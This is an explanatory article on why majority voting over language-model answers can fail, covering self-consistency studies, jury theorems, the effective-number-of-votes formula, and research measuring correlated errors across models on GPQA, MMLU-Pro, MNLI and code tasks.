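Majority voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. He drew about 64 answers to each question and compared the accuracy of a 64-vote majority with that of a single answer. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6 per cent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 per cent for Llama.

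Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for Llama, because the gains were larger than the losses. Voting can lower accuracy by at most 20 percentage points on a question the model answers correctly 20 per cent of the time, but can raise it by up to 60 points where the correct answer is the most common one and appears 40 per cent of the time. The largest loss on any question was 47 points, while the largest gains were 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

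Bahuguna set his hypotheses using 47 of the questions and tested them on the other 151. He had predicted that voting would hurt on at least a third of those, and it hurt on 60.3 per cent for Qwen and 65.6 per cent for Llama. Voting did not improve Qwen's average accuracy on the 151 questions. The result for Llama is less surprising, because its single answers were barely better than random guesses among four options.

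An earlier study, by Chen and colleagues in 2024, concentrated on the average. Bahuguna reports that they showed a majority's accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of model calls grows. They attributed this to a mix of easy and hard questions, as in the code example, and used a few samples to estimate the best number of calls.

Bahuguna tried to decide question by question whether to vote. In one test, he drew eight answers, accepted the leading one if at least three quarters agreed, and otherwise took a 64-vote majority. Accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of the accuracy from always using 64 votes. Strong agreement was a poor guide to correctness. When at least three quarters of all samples agreed, the leading answer was right 52.5 per cent of the time for Qwen and 28.6 per cent for Llama.

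Agreement shows how strongly a model prefers an answer, not whether the answer is right. Comparing agreement across questions can still help identify right answers if the model's strong preferences are usually right. Llama's strong preferences were right no more often than its weak ones, and Bahuguna leaves the reason open.

He also measured the margin by which the model's chosen option letter was more probable than the next best. Across all questions, Qwen's correct answers had a very large margin slightly more often than its wrong ones, 82.0 per cent of the time against 76.2 per cent. He found no detectable difference between correct and wrong answers to the same question. Even answers that disagreed with the leading one typically had odds of hundreds of millions to one over the next option. The margin therefore helps a little in predicting which questions the model will get right, but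 not in choosing between conflicting answers to the same question.

### Are repeated errors just a stable preference?

Strong agreement on a wrong answer might suggest that the samples are dependent. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether independent samples from a model with a fixed preference would agree just as strongly. They ran five openly available models, with 9 to 122 billion parameters, on GPQA Diamond and on 200 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They collected four runs of 32 answers for each question.

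Whenever the leading answer in a run was wrong, they used the other runs on that question to estimate how often the model gave the correct answer and each wrong one. They then simulated independent votes with those probabilities and kept the simulated runs that also ended in a wrong answer. Agreement in the simulations was between 1.00 and 1.06 times the real figure in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. The small excess matched the error they expected from estimating the probabilities with so few runs. For these models, independent draws from fixed probabilities were enough to explain the agreement.

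Older data on three versions of GPT-4.1 gave a different result. The simulations reproduced 81 to 93 per cent of the agreement on GPQA Diamond but only 59 to 78 per cent on AIME. These data came from 53 people who each wrote their own prompts. All the answers in a run shared a prompt, but other runs on the same question could use different ones. The prompt was therefore a common cause of the answers in a run, and the simulations did not hold it fixed. When Zhang and colleagues let the model's preferences vary between runs, they could more than account for the missing agreement on AIME. All the GPT-4.1 results came from these older data and all the results for the other models came from the controlled runs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts.

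### What carries over to stronger models?

Convergence on the modal answer doesn't depend on a model's size. What changes with ability is how many questions have a wrong modal answer.

When a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, the model gives the correct answer at most half the time. If its average accuracy is 90 per cent, this can happen on at most 20 per cent of questions, so voting over many samples could not hurt on most questions. Bahuguna's figures, by contrast, come from models that were right only about a third of the time. In Zhang and colleagues' test of a 122-billion-parameter model on AIME, voting raised accuracy from 22.2 to 26.6 per cent.

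Stronger models make fewer errors, but they may still repeat the ones they make. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues, which found that errors a model repeats across samples were no less frequent in larger models. Bahuguna cites tests of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions in several equivalent wordings. The models answered about nine in ten correctly, but 60 per cent of their errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8 across the wordings. Those tests changed the wording instead of resampling one prompt, so they don't directly measure how often voting fails.

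Bahuguna also tried to test three models that write out long reasoning before they answer, but he could not measure how often voting hurts them. One was unavailable on the hosting service he used, and the other two often reached the output limit before answering.

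## How correlated errors limit a majority

If two code reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, the second adds less information than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. A formula from survey statistics measures this loss by converting correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent votes.

### The effective number of votes

Suppose n voters each have competence p, and let r be the correlation between any two of them being right. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. One score has variance p(1 − p), and two scores have covariance rp(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, which count each pair twice. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of correct votes:

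p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

For independent votes, the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)r, so the share of correct votes varies as much as it would with only

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent votes. This is the effective number of votes. Bay and Yearick credit the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish and compare a model's repeated answers to people from one household in a survey, who tend to be alike.

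If the correlation r is positive, the effective number of votes cannot exceed 1/r. With a correlation of 0.1, ten votes are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, a hundred are equivalent to 9.2, and no number of votes is equivalent to more than ten. For the code reviewer whose answers had a correlation of 0.23 across functions, the limit is a little over four.

When some pairs are more correlated than others, the formula still holds for equally competent voters if r is the average over all pairs. Suppose a team runs three reviewers on each of two base models, with a correlation of 0.5 between reviewers on the same model and 0.1 between reviewers on different models. The average over the 15 pairs is 0.26, so the six votes are worth 2.6 independent votes. Six reviewers on six different models, with a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, would be worth four independent votes.

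A negative correlation makes the effective number larger than n, but the correlation can't be strongly negative in a large group. Since a variance is never below zero, r must be at least −1/(n − 1). *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) explains that in the extreme case, where one voter is right exactly when another is wrong, a third can't be the opposite of both.

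### Precision is not accuracy

The effective number measures how precisely the share of correct votes estimates p. In Bay and Yearick's data on competition mathematics, the correlation across problems was about 0.40, so 256 answers to one problem give about as much evidence of the model's average accuracy as 2.5 answers to different problems. Someone testing the model would learn much more by adding problems than by collecting more answers to the same one.

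The effective number doesn't give the accuracy of a majority vote. Compare two code reviewers with an average competence of 0.8. Reviewer A is always right on half of all functions and right 60 per cent of the time on the rest. Reviewer B is right 90 per cent of the time on four fifths of functions and 40 per cent of the time on the rest. For both, the correlation between two answers about the same randomly chosen function is 0.25. The table gives the accuracy of a majority when the team samples each reviewer repeatedly:

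| Votes | Effective number of votes | Majority accuracy, Reviewer A | Majority accuracy, Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.824 | 0.848 |
| 11 | 3.1 | 0.877 | 0.849 |
| 101 | 3.9 | 0.990 | 0.804 |
| No limit | 4.0 | 1.000 | 0.800 |

Reviewer B does better than Reviewer A with three votes and much worse with 101. The effective number of votes levels off at four for both, but Reviewer A's majority keeps improving with more votes because Reviewer A is right more often than wrong on every function.

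### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

Knowing how every pair of voters is correlated is not enough to determine the majority's accuracy. Suppose three voters are each right half the time, and the first two are independent. If the third is right exactly when one of the others is right and the other is wrong, the number of correct votes is always zero or two, and the majority is right three quarters of the time. If the third is instead right exactly when the other two are both right or both wrong, the number is always one or three, and the majority is right only one quarter of the time. In both cases, every pair of voters is independent.

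| Number of correct votes | Probability if always even | Probability if always odd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Majority right | 3/4 | 1/4 |

In both columns, any two voters are both right a quarter of the time, as they would be if they voted independently. So every pairwise correlation is zero, and the effective number of votes is three. But any two votes determine the third, and this dependence makes the majority right three quarters of the time in one column and one quarter of the time in the other. If all three votes were independent, the majority would be right half the time.

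Kaniovski calculated the possible range of a majority's accuracy in other cases. If three voters are each right 75 per cent of the time and each pair has a correlation of 0.2, their majority can be right anywhere from 70 to 90 per cent of the time, compared with 84.4 per cent for independent voters. A group with positively correlated votes can therefore be right more often than a group of independent voters, or less often than one voter alone.

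The majority's accuracy depends on how the mistakes are grouped. It is lowest, at 70 per cent, when wrong votes tend to come in pairs, with all three voters right 55 per cent of the time, exactly two right 15 per cent and only one right 30 per cent. It is highest, at 90 per cent, when wrong votes come singly or all at once, with all three voters right 45 per cent of the time, exactly two right 45 per cent and none right 10 per cent. This is because a single wrong vote doesn't change the majority's answer, and a third makes no difference once two voters are wrong.

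To get a single figure, one has to assume something about the dependence beyond pairs. Kaniovski proved a theorem for each of two such assumptions. If there is no dependence beyond pairs, positive correlation always lowers the majority's accuracy when voters are better than chance. For three voters, his formula gives

majority accuracy − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)(1 − 3r),

so they beat a single voter only if the correlation is below one third. In the example with p = 0.75 and r = 0.2, they are right 78.8 per cent of the time. This assumption only suits small groups or weak correlations. With 101 voters, it is consistent with a positive correlation of at most 0.02.

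His other theorem assumes that, among the patterns of votes with the required correlation, the voters follow the one closest to independence, measured by the sum of squared differences. Under this assumption, correlation has no effect on the majority's accuracy if the voters are equally competent, and the majority of the three voters is right 84.4 per cent of the time. Neither assumption follows from the correlations, so a team that has measured only pairwise correlations can't tell which theorem applies.

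### When large groups still succeed

A low correlation does guarantee some accuracy, whatever its cause. Applying Chebyshev's inequality to the variance of correlated votes gives

probability of a wrong majority ≤ p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r] / [n(p − ½)²].

As the group grows, the right-hand side approaches rp(1 − p)/(p − ½)². For p = 0.8 this is about 1.8r, so an average correlation of r = 0.05 keeps the error of a very large group below about 9 per cent. With r = 0.25 the bound is 44 per cent. This is higher than a single voter's error of 20 per cent, so the bound doesn't show that the group does better than one voter.

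The bound shrinks to zero if the average correlation does. The economist Krishna Ladha proved jury theorems of this kind in 1992, with an upper limit on the average correlation. As Kaniovski summarises them, larger juries can tolerate less dependence. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, extended the large-group result to many other rules, including plurality voting and averaging. For a majority vote between two options, his conditions amount to the following:

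- Every voter's competence exceeds one half by at least some fixed margin.
- The average covariance between different voters' errors tends to zero as the group grows.

The majority's accuracy then tends to 1. The second condition allows strong correlations if they affect a small enough share of all pairs. Suppose reviewers come in teams of eleven, with a correlation of 0.3 within each team and none between teams. Correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + 10 × 0.3 = 4, so the effective number of reviewers is a quarter of the actual number and grows without limit as teams join. If there are only five teams and each keeps growing, the average correlation approaches 0.06 and the effective number can't exceed about 17. If each team ran on its own base model, adding base models would keep helping, but adding agents to the existing ones would soon stop helping.

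Pivato applies the same reasoning to social networks in which people's errors are correlated only with those of their direct contacts. The majority in a large group is likely to be right if the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the population, even if a few people have very many contacts. This condition isn't met if every pair of people has the same fixed chance of being connected, because the average number of contacts then grows in proportion to the population.

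Large groups can also fail when all voters rely on the same few unreliable sources. Pivato reports a 2004 result by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that even a very large group of such voters can't be more reliable than those sources taken together.

### Following an opinion leader

*Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) extended the jury theorem to voters who share an outside influence. In the basic model, an opinion leader forms a judgement with the same competence p as the voters but doesn't vote. Each voter copies the leader with probability λ, the leader's influence, and otherwise judges independently.

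*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) expresses a leader's influence as a correlation between votes. If each voter independently copies the leader with probability λ, two voters both copy the leader with probability λ². Their votes are then identical, and otherwise they are independent. If each vote is correct with probability p, the covariance is therefore λ²p(1 − p) and the correlation is λ². When each voter copies the leader half the time, the correlation is 0.25.

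When the leader is right, each voter is right with probability p + λ(1 − p), and a very large majority is almost certainly right. When the leader is wrong, the probability falls to p(1 − λ). The majority can still be right, but only if this is above one half, which requires

λ < 1 − 1/(2p).

For p = 0.8, the majority's accuracy tends to 1 as the group grows only if the influence is below 0.375 (a correlation below about 0.14). Above this threshold, the majority of a very large group is right only when the leader is, so its accuracy falls back to 0.8. Reviewer B's answers fit this model with an influence of 0.5, which gives a competence of 0.9 when the leader is right and 0.4 when the leader is wrong.

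Karge's version of the theorem also covers more than two options and gives a minimum accuracy for groups of a given size, which can be low. In one example, 100 voters choose among five options. They are on average 30 percentage points more likely to approve the correct option than any wrong one, and a leader with an influence of 0.1 is right half the time. The group's guaranteed accuracy is 48 per cent.

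His limit on correlation holds only if the dependence comes from such a leader. Reviewer A's answers have a correlation of 0.25, well above 0.14, yet the majority's accuracy tends to 1. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that result either. If a reviewer has a competence of 0.4 on 5 per cent of functions and about 0.82 on the others, average competence is 0.8 and the correlation is only about 0.05, but the majority's accuracy tends to 0.95.

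Karge also considers leaders who are more or less competent than the voters. If the leader's competence is c, the covariance is λ²c(1 − c), whatever the voters' own competence. A leader who is always wrong therefore produces no correlation, but does lower the voters' competence. With an influence of 0.5, voters who would be right 80 per cent of the time on their own are right only 40 per cent of the time, and a large majority is almost always wrong. A good leader can make the majority more accurate. If voters with a competence of 0.45 half the time copy a leader with a competence of 0.9, a large majority is right 90 per cent of the time, whereas without the leader it would almost always be wrong.

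Influence can also spread from voter to voter. Pivato describes work by Sven Berg and by Ladha that models this as draws from an urn. Suppose the urn starts with four balls marked "right" and one marked "wrong", and each voter draws a ball, votes accordingly, and returns it with another of the same kind. Each vote has an overall 80 per cent chance of being right, but early mistakes make later ones more likely. The correlation between any two votes is 1/6. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy tends to 15/16, or about 94 per cent, which is better than a single voter's but short of certainty.

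### A shared factor that varies by degree

An opinion leader is either right or wrong, but many shared influences vary by degree. A function's code, for example, can be anything from clear to thoroughly misleading. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, describe this with a model that credit analysts also use. Each voter i has a hidden score

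Zᵢ = √ρ W + √(1 − ρ) εᵢ.

W is common to all voters, and a high W means that the question is misleading. The term εᵢ belongs to voter i alone. W and all the εᵢ are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal quantity is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. A voter is right if their score is below Φ⁻¹(p), which happens with probability p. The correlation between two voters' scores is ρ.

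For a question with W = w, the votes are independent and each is right with probability

Φ([Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ w] / √(1 − ρ)).

A very large majority is right if this probability is above one half and wrong if it is below. Since Φ(0) = ½, the majority is wrong when √ρ w exceeds Φ⁻¹(p), or w > Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ. The probability of drawing such a question is the limiting error:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ).

With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.84 and √ρ is 0.77, so the limiting error is Φ(−1.09), or about 14 per cent. A single voter is wrong 20 per cent of the time, so even an unlimited number of voters removes less than a third of the errors. The table gives the limiting error for other values:

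| Competence | Error of one voter | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40% | 21% | 32% | 37% | 39% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 0.4% | 6% | 14% | 19% |
| 0.95 | 5% | below 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 4.1% |

At the same ρ, voting removes a larger share of errors when voters are more competent. When ρ is 0.6, a group of unlimited size removes about two thirds of errors if competence is 0.95, but only about 7 per cent if competence is 0.60.

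Unlike the opinion-leader model, this one has no threshold below which the error disappears. The normal distribution has no upper limit, so for any positive ρ some questions are misleading enough to make the majority wrong. When ρ is small, these questions are so rare that they hardly affect the majority's accuracy.

Li and Hai also prove that, if ρ is positive whichever option is correct, no other way of counting the votes can bring the error to zero. A very large group's votes reveal only the proportion in favour of each option, and in this model any proportion can occur whichever option is correct.

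### Latent and observed correlation

In this model, ρ is the latent correlation between voters' hidden scores. The r in the effective number of votes is the observed correlation between the votes themselves, which are only right or wrong. When voters are positively correlated, r is smaller than ρ because turning a score into a vote discards information. A voter who was barely right counts the same as one who was right by a wide margin.

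The two are linked by

r = [P(both right) − p²] / [p(1 − p)],

where P(both right) is the probability that two scores with correlation ρ are both below Φ⁻¹(p). For ρ = 0.6, the observed correlation is about 0.41 at a competence of 0.5, 0.37 at 0.8 and 0.27 at 0.95. A better group can therefore have a lower observed correlation even if the shared factor is just as strong.

Confusing the observed correlation r with the latent correlation ρ gives wrong answers. For voters with a competence of 0.8, a latent correlation of 0.6 produces an observed correlation of about 0.37. Using 0.37 as ρ in the formula for the limiting error gives about 8 per cent instead of 14. Using 0.6 as r gives a ceiling of 1.7 on the effective number of votes instead of 2.7.

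Statisticians estimate the latent correlation from how often two voters are right together, and call the result a tetrachoric correlation. The method fails when a voter gives nearly the same answer every time, because there is then too little variation to compare. Li and Hai calculate this correlation for pairs of language models, and also estimate it separately for cases the group should accept and cases it should reject. If reviewers have a competence of 0.8 on both sound and flawed functions, but a latent correlation of 0.3 on the sound ones and 0.6 on the flawed ones, the majority of a very large group wrongly rejects about 6 per cent of the sound functions and wrongly accepts about 14 per cent of the flawed ones.

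A tetrachoric correlation also assumes that the hidden scores are normally distributed, which pairs of votes can't confirm. Under that assumption, a competence of 0.8 and an observed correlation of 0.25 imply a correlation of about 0.44 between the hidden scores and a limiting error of about 10 per cent. Reviewers A and B have this same competence and observed correlation, but their limiting errors are zero and 20 per cent.

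## How correlated the errors of AI models are

Whether a panel of AI models is more accurate than its members depends on how often the models fail on the same questions. Researchers have measured this overlap in several ways, and their figures are hard to compare without knowing what each measure counts.

### Why raw agreement proves little

Two accurate models often agree even if their errors are unrelated. If two independent models are each right on 95 per cent of questions, both are right, and therefore agree, on about 90 per cent.

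Frequent disagreement doesn't show that errors are independent. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared models' answers to two sets of multiple-choice questions, GPQA and the broader MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects. Pairs of models that each scored above 60 per cent disagreed on 16 to 38 per cent of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17 to 32 per cent of the GPQA questions. Yang and Wang concluded that models with similar scores make different mistakes.

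AI models can make different mistakes and still have strongly correlated errors. If two models are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, exactly one of them is right on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 per cent of questions, so they disagree at least that often. If two models with the same accuracy disagree on only 30 per cent of questions, the correlation between their errors is at least 1 − 0.30/0.42, or about 0.29.

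Yang and Wang also had eight models score pupils' essays from an American trial of a literacy programme. The estimated effect of the programme was 0.44 with human scores and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with the models' scores. Although the models' estimates varied widely, all eight were lower than the estimate from human scores, so their average would have been lower too.

### Measuring shared errors

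Suppose two models answer the same 100 four-option questions, and each gets 20 wrong. Both are wrong on 10 questions, and on 6 of those they choose the same wrong option.

One measure is how often the models agree when both are wrong, which here is 60 per cent. If they chose at random among the three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time. This measure excludes agreement on right answers, but it doesn't take into account how often both models are wrong. It is also useless for yes-or-no questions, because two wrong models always give the same answer.

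Another measure is the correlation between models' error vectors. A model's error vector is a list with a 1 for each question it got wrong and a 0 for each one it got right. In the example, the correlation is (0.10 − 0.2²)/(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.375. The formula for the effective number of votes uses this correlation. The correlation doesn't depend on which wrong answer each model gave, although identical wrong answers do more harm than scattered ones under plurality rule.

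Both measures can be high simply because some questions are hard. Suppose that 20 of the 100 questions are hard, and that each model gets 60 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the other 80 wrong. If the models' errors were independent at each level of difficulty, we would expect both models to be wrong on 20 × 0.6² + 80 × 0.1² = 8 questions. Ignoring difficulty, we would expect only 4, so difficulty explains four of the six extra shared errors.

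The correlation between models' errors should be left uncorrected for question difficulty when the aim is to predict how well a panel will do, because the majority can get a hard question wrong whatever makes it hard. Correcting for difficulty is useful for finding out whether the models share faults that difficulty doesn't explain.

*Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis* (Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues, 2024), an early study of language models, applied Condorcet's theorem to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and simpler language models that judged the sentiment of texts. It used neither kind of measure. The researchers instead took the large models' failure to outperform the simpler ones as a sign that the models' decisions were not independent. This is weak evidence, because a model's accuracy doesn't show which errors it shares with other models, and unequal competence can also keep a majority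 from improving on its best member.

### Shared wrong answers across 350 models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the published answers of more than 350 models. The first dataset, from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The second, from Stanford University's HELM leaderboard, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options.

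When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60 per cent of the time on HELM. If they had chosen among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed 13 per cent of the time on Hugging Face and 33 per cent on HELM. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5 per cent of pairs on HELM agreed more often than they would have at random.

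Some of the pairs whose errors matched most closely were obviously related. Two Llama models, one of which was built on the text-only version of the family, gave the same wrong answer to 97 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, but both were wrong on about 22 per cent of the HELM questions and gave the same wrong answer to almost all of them.

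They then used regression to estimate how a pair's characteristics relate to how often the two models agree when both are wrong. The table gives the change in percentage points. A standard deviation measures how much accuracy varies among the models on each leaderboard.

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
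| One model a standard deviation more accurate than average | +1.3 | +5.5 |
| Both models a standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |

On HELM, when two models of average accuracy from different developers both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. When both models were a standard deviation more accurate, the figure was about 74 per cent. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where model sizes were known, models of similar size also agreed more often. Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that includes the probabilities models assign to each answer.

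Kim and colleagues suggest that models' errors are converging as the models improve. Another explanation is that stronger models get the easy questions right, and the questions they still miss often have a single tempting wrong answer. The researchers acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, though better models may be more likely to choose those closer to the truth. More accurate models also make fewer errors, so the total number of errors they have in common can fall even as a larger proportion of their errors match.

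A third dataset had no answer key. Twenty models scored how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, and people scored 450 of the 1,800 pairs. Kim and colleagues subtracted the human score from each model's score and correlated the differences. For two models of average quality from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. This probably overstates how much the models share errors, because a mistake in the human score shifts both differences in the same direction.

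Correlated scores can lead every firm to reject the same applicants. In a simulation, 20 firms each used a model to choose the top quarter of applicants for the same job description, and about a fifth of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent, would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared errors may not explain all of the difference.

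### A panel of nine models

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how correlated errors affect a majority vote. The panel had nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

In the main test, each model read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli took 1,000 of these sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset. For each pair, 100 people had already given an answer, and he counted the most common one as correct.

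The average correlation between two models' error vectors was 0.391, so nine votes were worth only 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6. All nine models were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item.

To predict how well independent models would do, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed. Within each group, he estimated how often each model gave each answer, depending on which answer was correct. He then simulated votes in which every model answered independently at those rates. The simulated majority was right about 94 per cent of the time, while the real majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time.

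He repeated the analysis on three other datasets. SNLI has the same task as MNLI. The task in AlphaNLI is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains some observations, and the task in RewardBench is to choose the better of two responses to a prompt.

| Dataset | Average error correlation | Effective number of votes | Panel accuracy | Best single model | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
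| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel matched the accuracy of the best single model on MNLI but was less accurate than the best single model on the other three datasets. For six of the nine models, removing just that model made the majority vote slightly more accurate on MNLI.

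Using models from different developers helped little. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation only 0.047 higher than pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the seven remaining votes were equivalent to only 1.93 independent votes. Changing the wording, reordering the labels and making the output more random hardly affected the correlation. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 per cent.

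### How much of this is ambiguity?

Kohli treated the most common human answer as correct on the three language datasets, and he drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most. If 49 annotators choose one answer and 47 another, nine models that choose the second count as making nine identical errors, though their answer may be just as defensible. Of the 51 MNLI items that every model got wrong, 36 came from the third with the most human disagreement. On average, 35 per cent of the annotators had chosen the panel's supposedly wrong answer.

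Other evidence links models' disagreement with humans to ambiguity. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 13 models on texts that two people had labelled. The models disagreed with the human labels, and with one another, far more on texts that the two people had labelled differently.

But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80 per cent of annotators agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. On RewardBench, where the correct answers don't come from a divided human vote, they were worth 1.99.

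Human annotators also make correlated errors. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item and found that they were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. By the same formula, their correlation is 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models on the same datasets. The comparison favours the humans because the majority of these annotators defines the correct answer, so a large enough sample of them would be right on almost every item, however misleading it was.

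The predicted accuracy of 94 per cent also depends on how the simulation accounts for difficulty. Kohli's simulation treats all items within a group as equally hard, though some will be much harder for the models than others. Difficulty explained 6.8 per cent of the gap on MNLI with three groups and 13.5 per cent with ten. Human disagreement is also an imperfect guide to which items are hard for models, so a better measure of difficulty might explain more of the gap. Less of the shortfall could then be attributed to faults the models share.

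The comparison with the best single model involves some hindsight, because Kohli picked that model using the same answers he used to compare it with the panel. The best model was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. A team would need questions with known answers to choose correctly in advance. Still, a lead of 6.5 points on 1,000 SNLI items is too large to be mainly luck.

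Several of the models he used were already old, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Kim, Kohli, and Kuai and colleagues (whose study comes next) tested no models newer than early 2026, so their figures may not hold for models released since the middle of that year.

### Shared errors beyond shared difficulty

In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish errors that models share because they have the same faults from errors they share because the questions are hard. They tested 18 models from six families, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 biology and psychology questions from MMLU-Pro.

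For each pair of models, they measured a question's difficulty, d, by the share of the other 16 models that got it wrong. They then estimated each model's probability of failing at that difficulty, p. If Y is 1 when a model fails and 0 when it succeeds, their index for models i and j is the average over all questions of

(1 − d)(YᵢYⱼ − pᵢpⱼ).

The first bracket gives more weight to easy questions, because two good models that both fail an easy question are more likely to share a specific fault. The second bracket is the difference between the actual and expected number of shared failures. If the models' failures are independent at each level of difficulty, the expected value of the index is zero.

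Two successive Llama models had the highest value, but the next highest was for Llama 2 and a Qwen model from a different company. Kuai and colleagues also tested whether pairs of models chose the same wrong option more often than would be expected from its appeal to models in general, which they estimated from the other models' wrong answers. The pairs that did so included GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

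These results show that some pairs of models share more errors than other models' failures would predict. But the method can't detect a fault that all 18 models share. If every model has the same misconception, the question looks hard and its wrong answer looks tempting, so the correction removes the shared error. Kohli's use of human disagreement avoids this problem, but it is a less accurate guide to which questions are difficult for models.

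The choice of measure also matters when models judge other models' answers. Kuai and colleagues used three models as judges on separate questions and checked how often the answers they accepted were correct. A judge tended to be less reliable on answers from models with which it had a high index (a rank correlation of 0.51). The ordinary correlation of error vectors was almost unrelated to reliability (0.06). Differences in accuracy between the judged models may account for part of the 0.51 correlation, since a larger share of a weak model's accepted answers will be wrong even if the judge makes the same kinds of mistake with every model.

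### Code and open-ended writing

Models share errors when writing code as well as on multiple-choice tests. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tests programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Programs that looked different often failed on the same inputs. Using several models reduced this overlap the most, but only to a limited extent. Changing the programming language had a moderate effect and changing the prompting strategy had almost none, so giving copies of one model different instructions does little to make their failures independent.

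Researchers can measure how similar models' answers to open-ended requests are, but they can't compare the models' errors. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected answers from more than 70 models to 100 requests, such as to write a slogan or a metaphor. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared these lists on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82.

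These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar other answers to the same request would be. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request still had a similarity above 0.8. The original pairs exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some uniformity remained, but neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers compared it to a river. This shows a strong shared preference, not a shared error, and models that choose the same metaphor don't necessarily miss the same flaw in a program.

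### Where shared errors come from

Shared difficulty is the only proposed cause that these studies measured and tried to remove. It accounts for some of the correlation, but Kohli found more shared errors than measured difficulty could explain, as did Kuai and colleagues.

The evidence on developers and architecture shows only associations. Many models on the Hugging Face leaderboard were adapted from another model on it, so two with the same architecture may also share training data and even the parameters they started from. Kim and colleagues' regression can't show which of these causes the matching errors.

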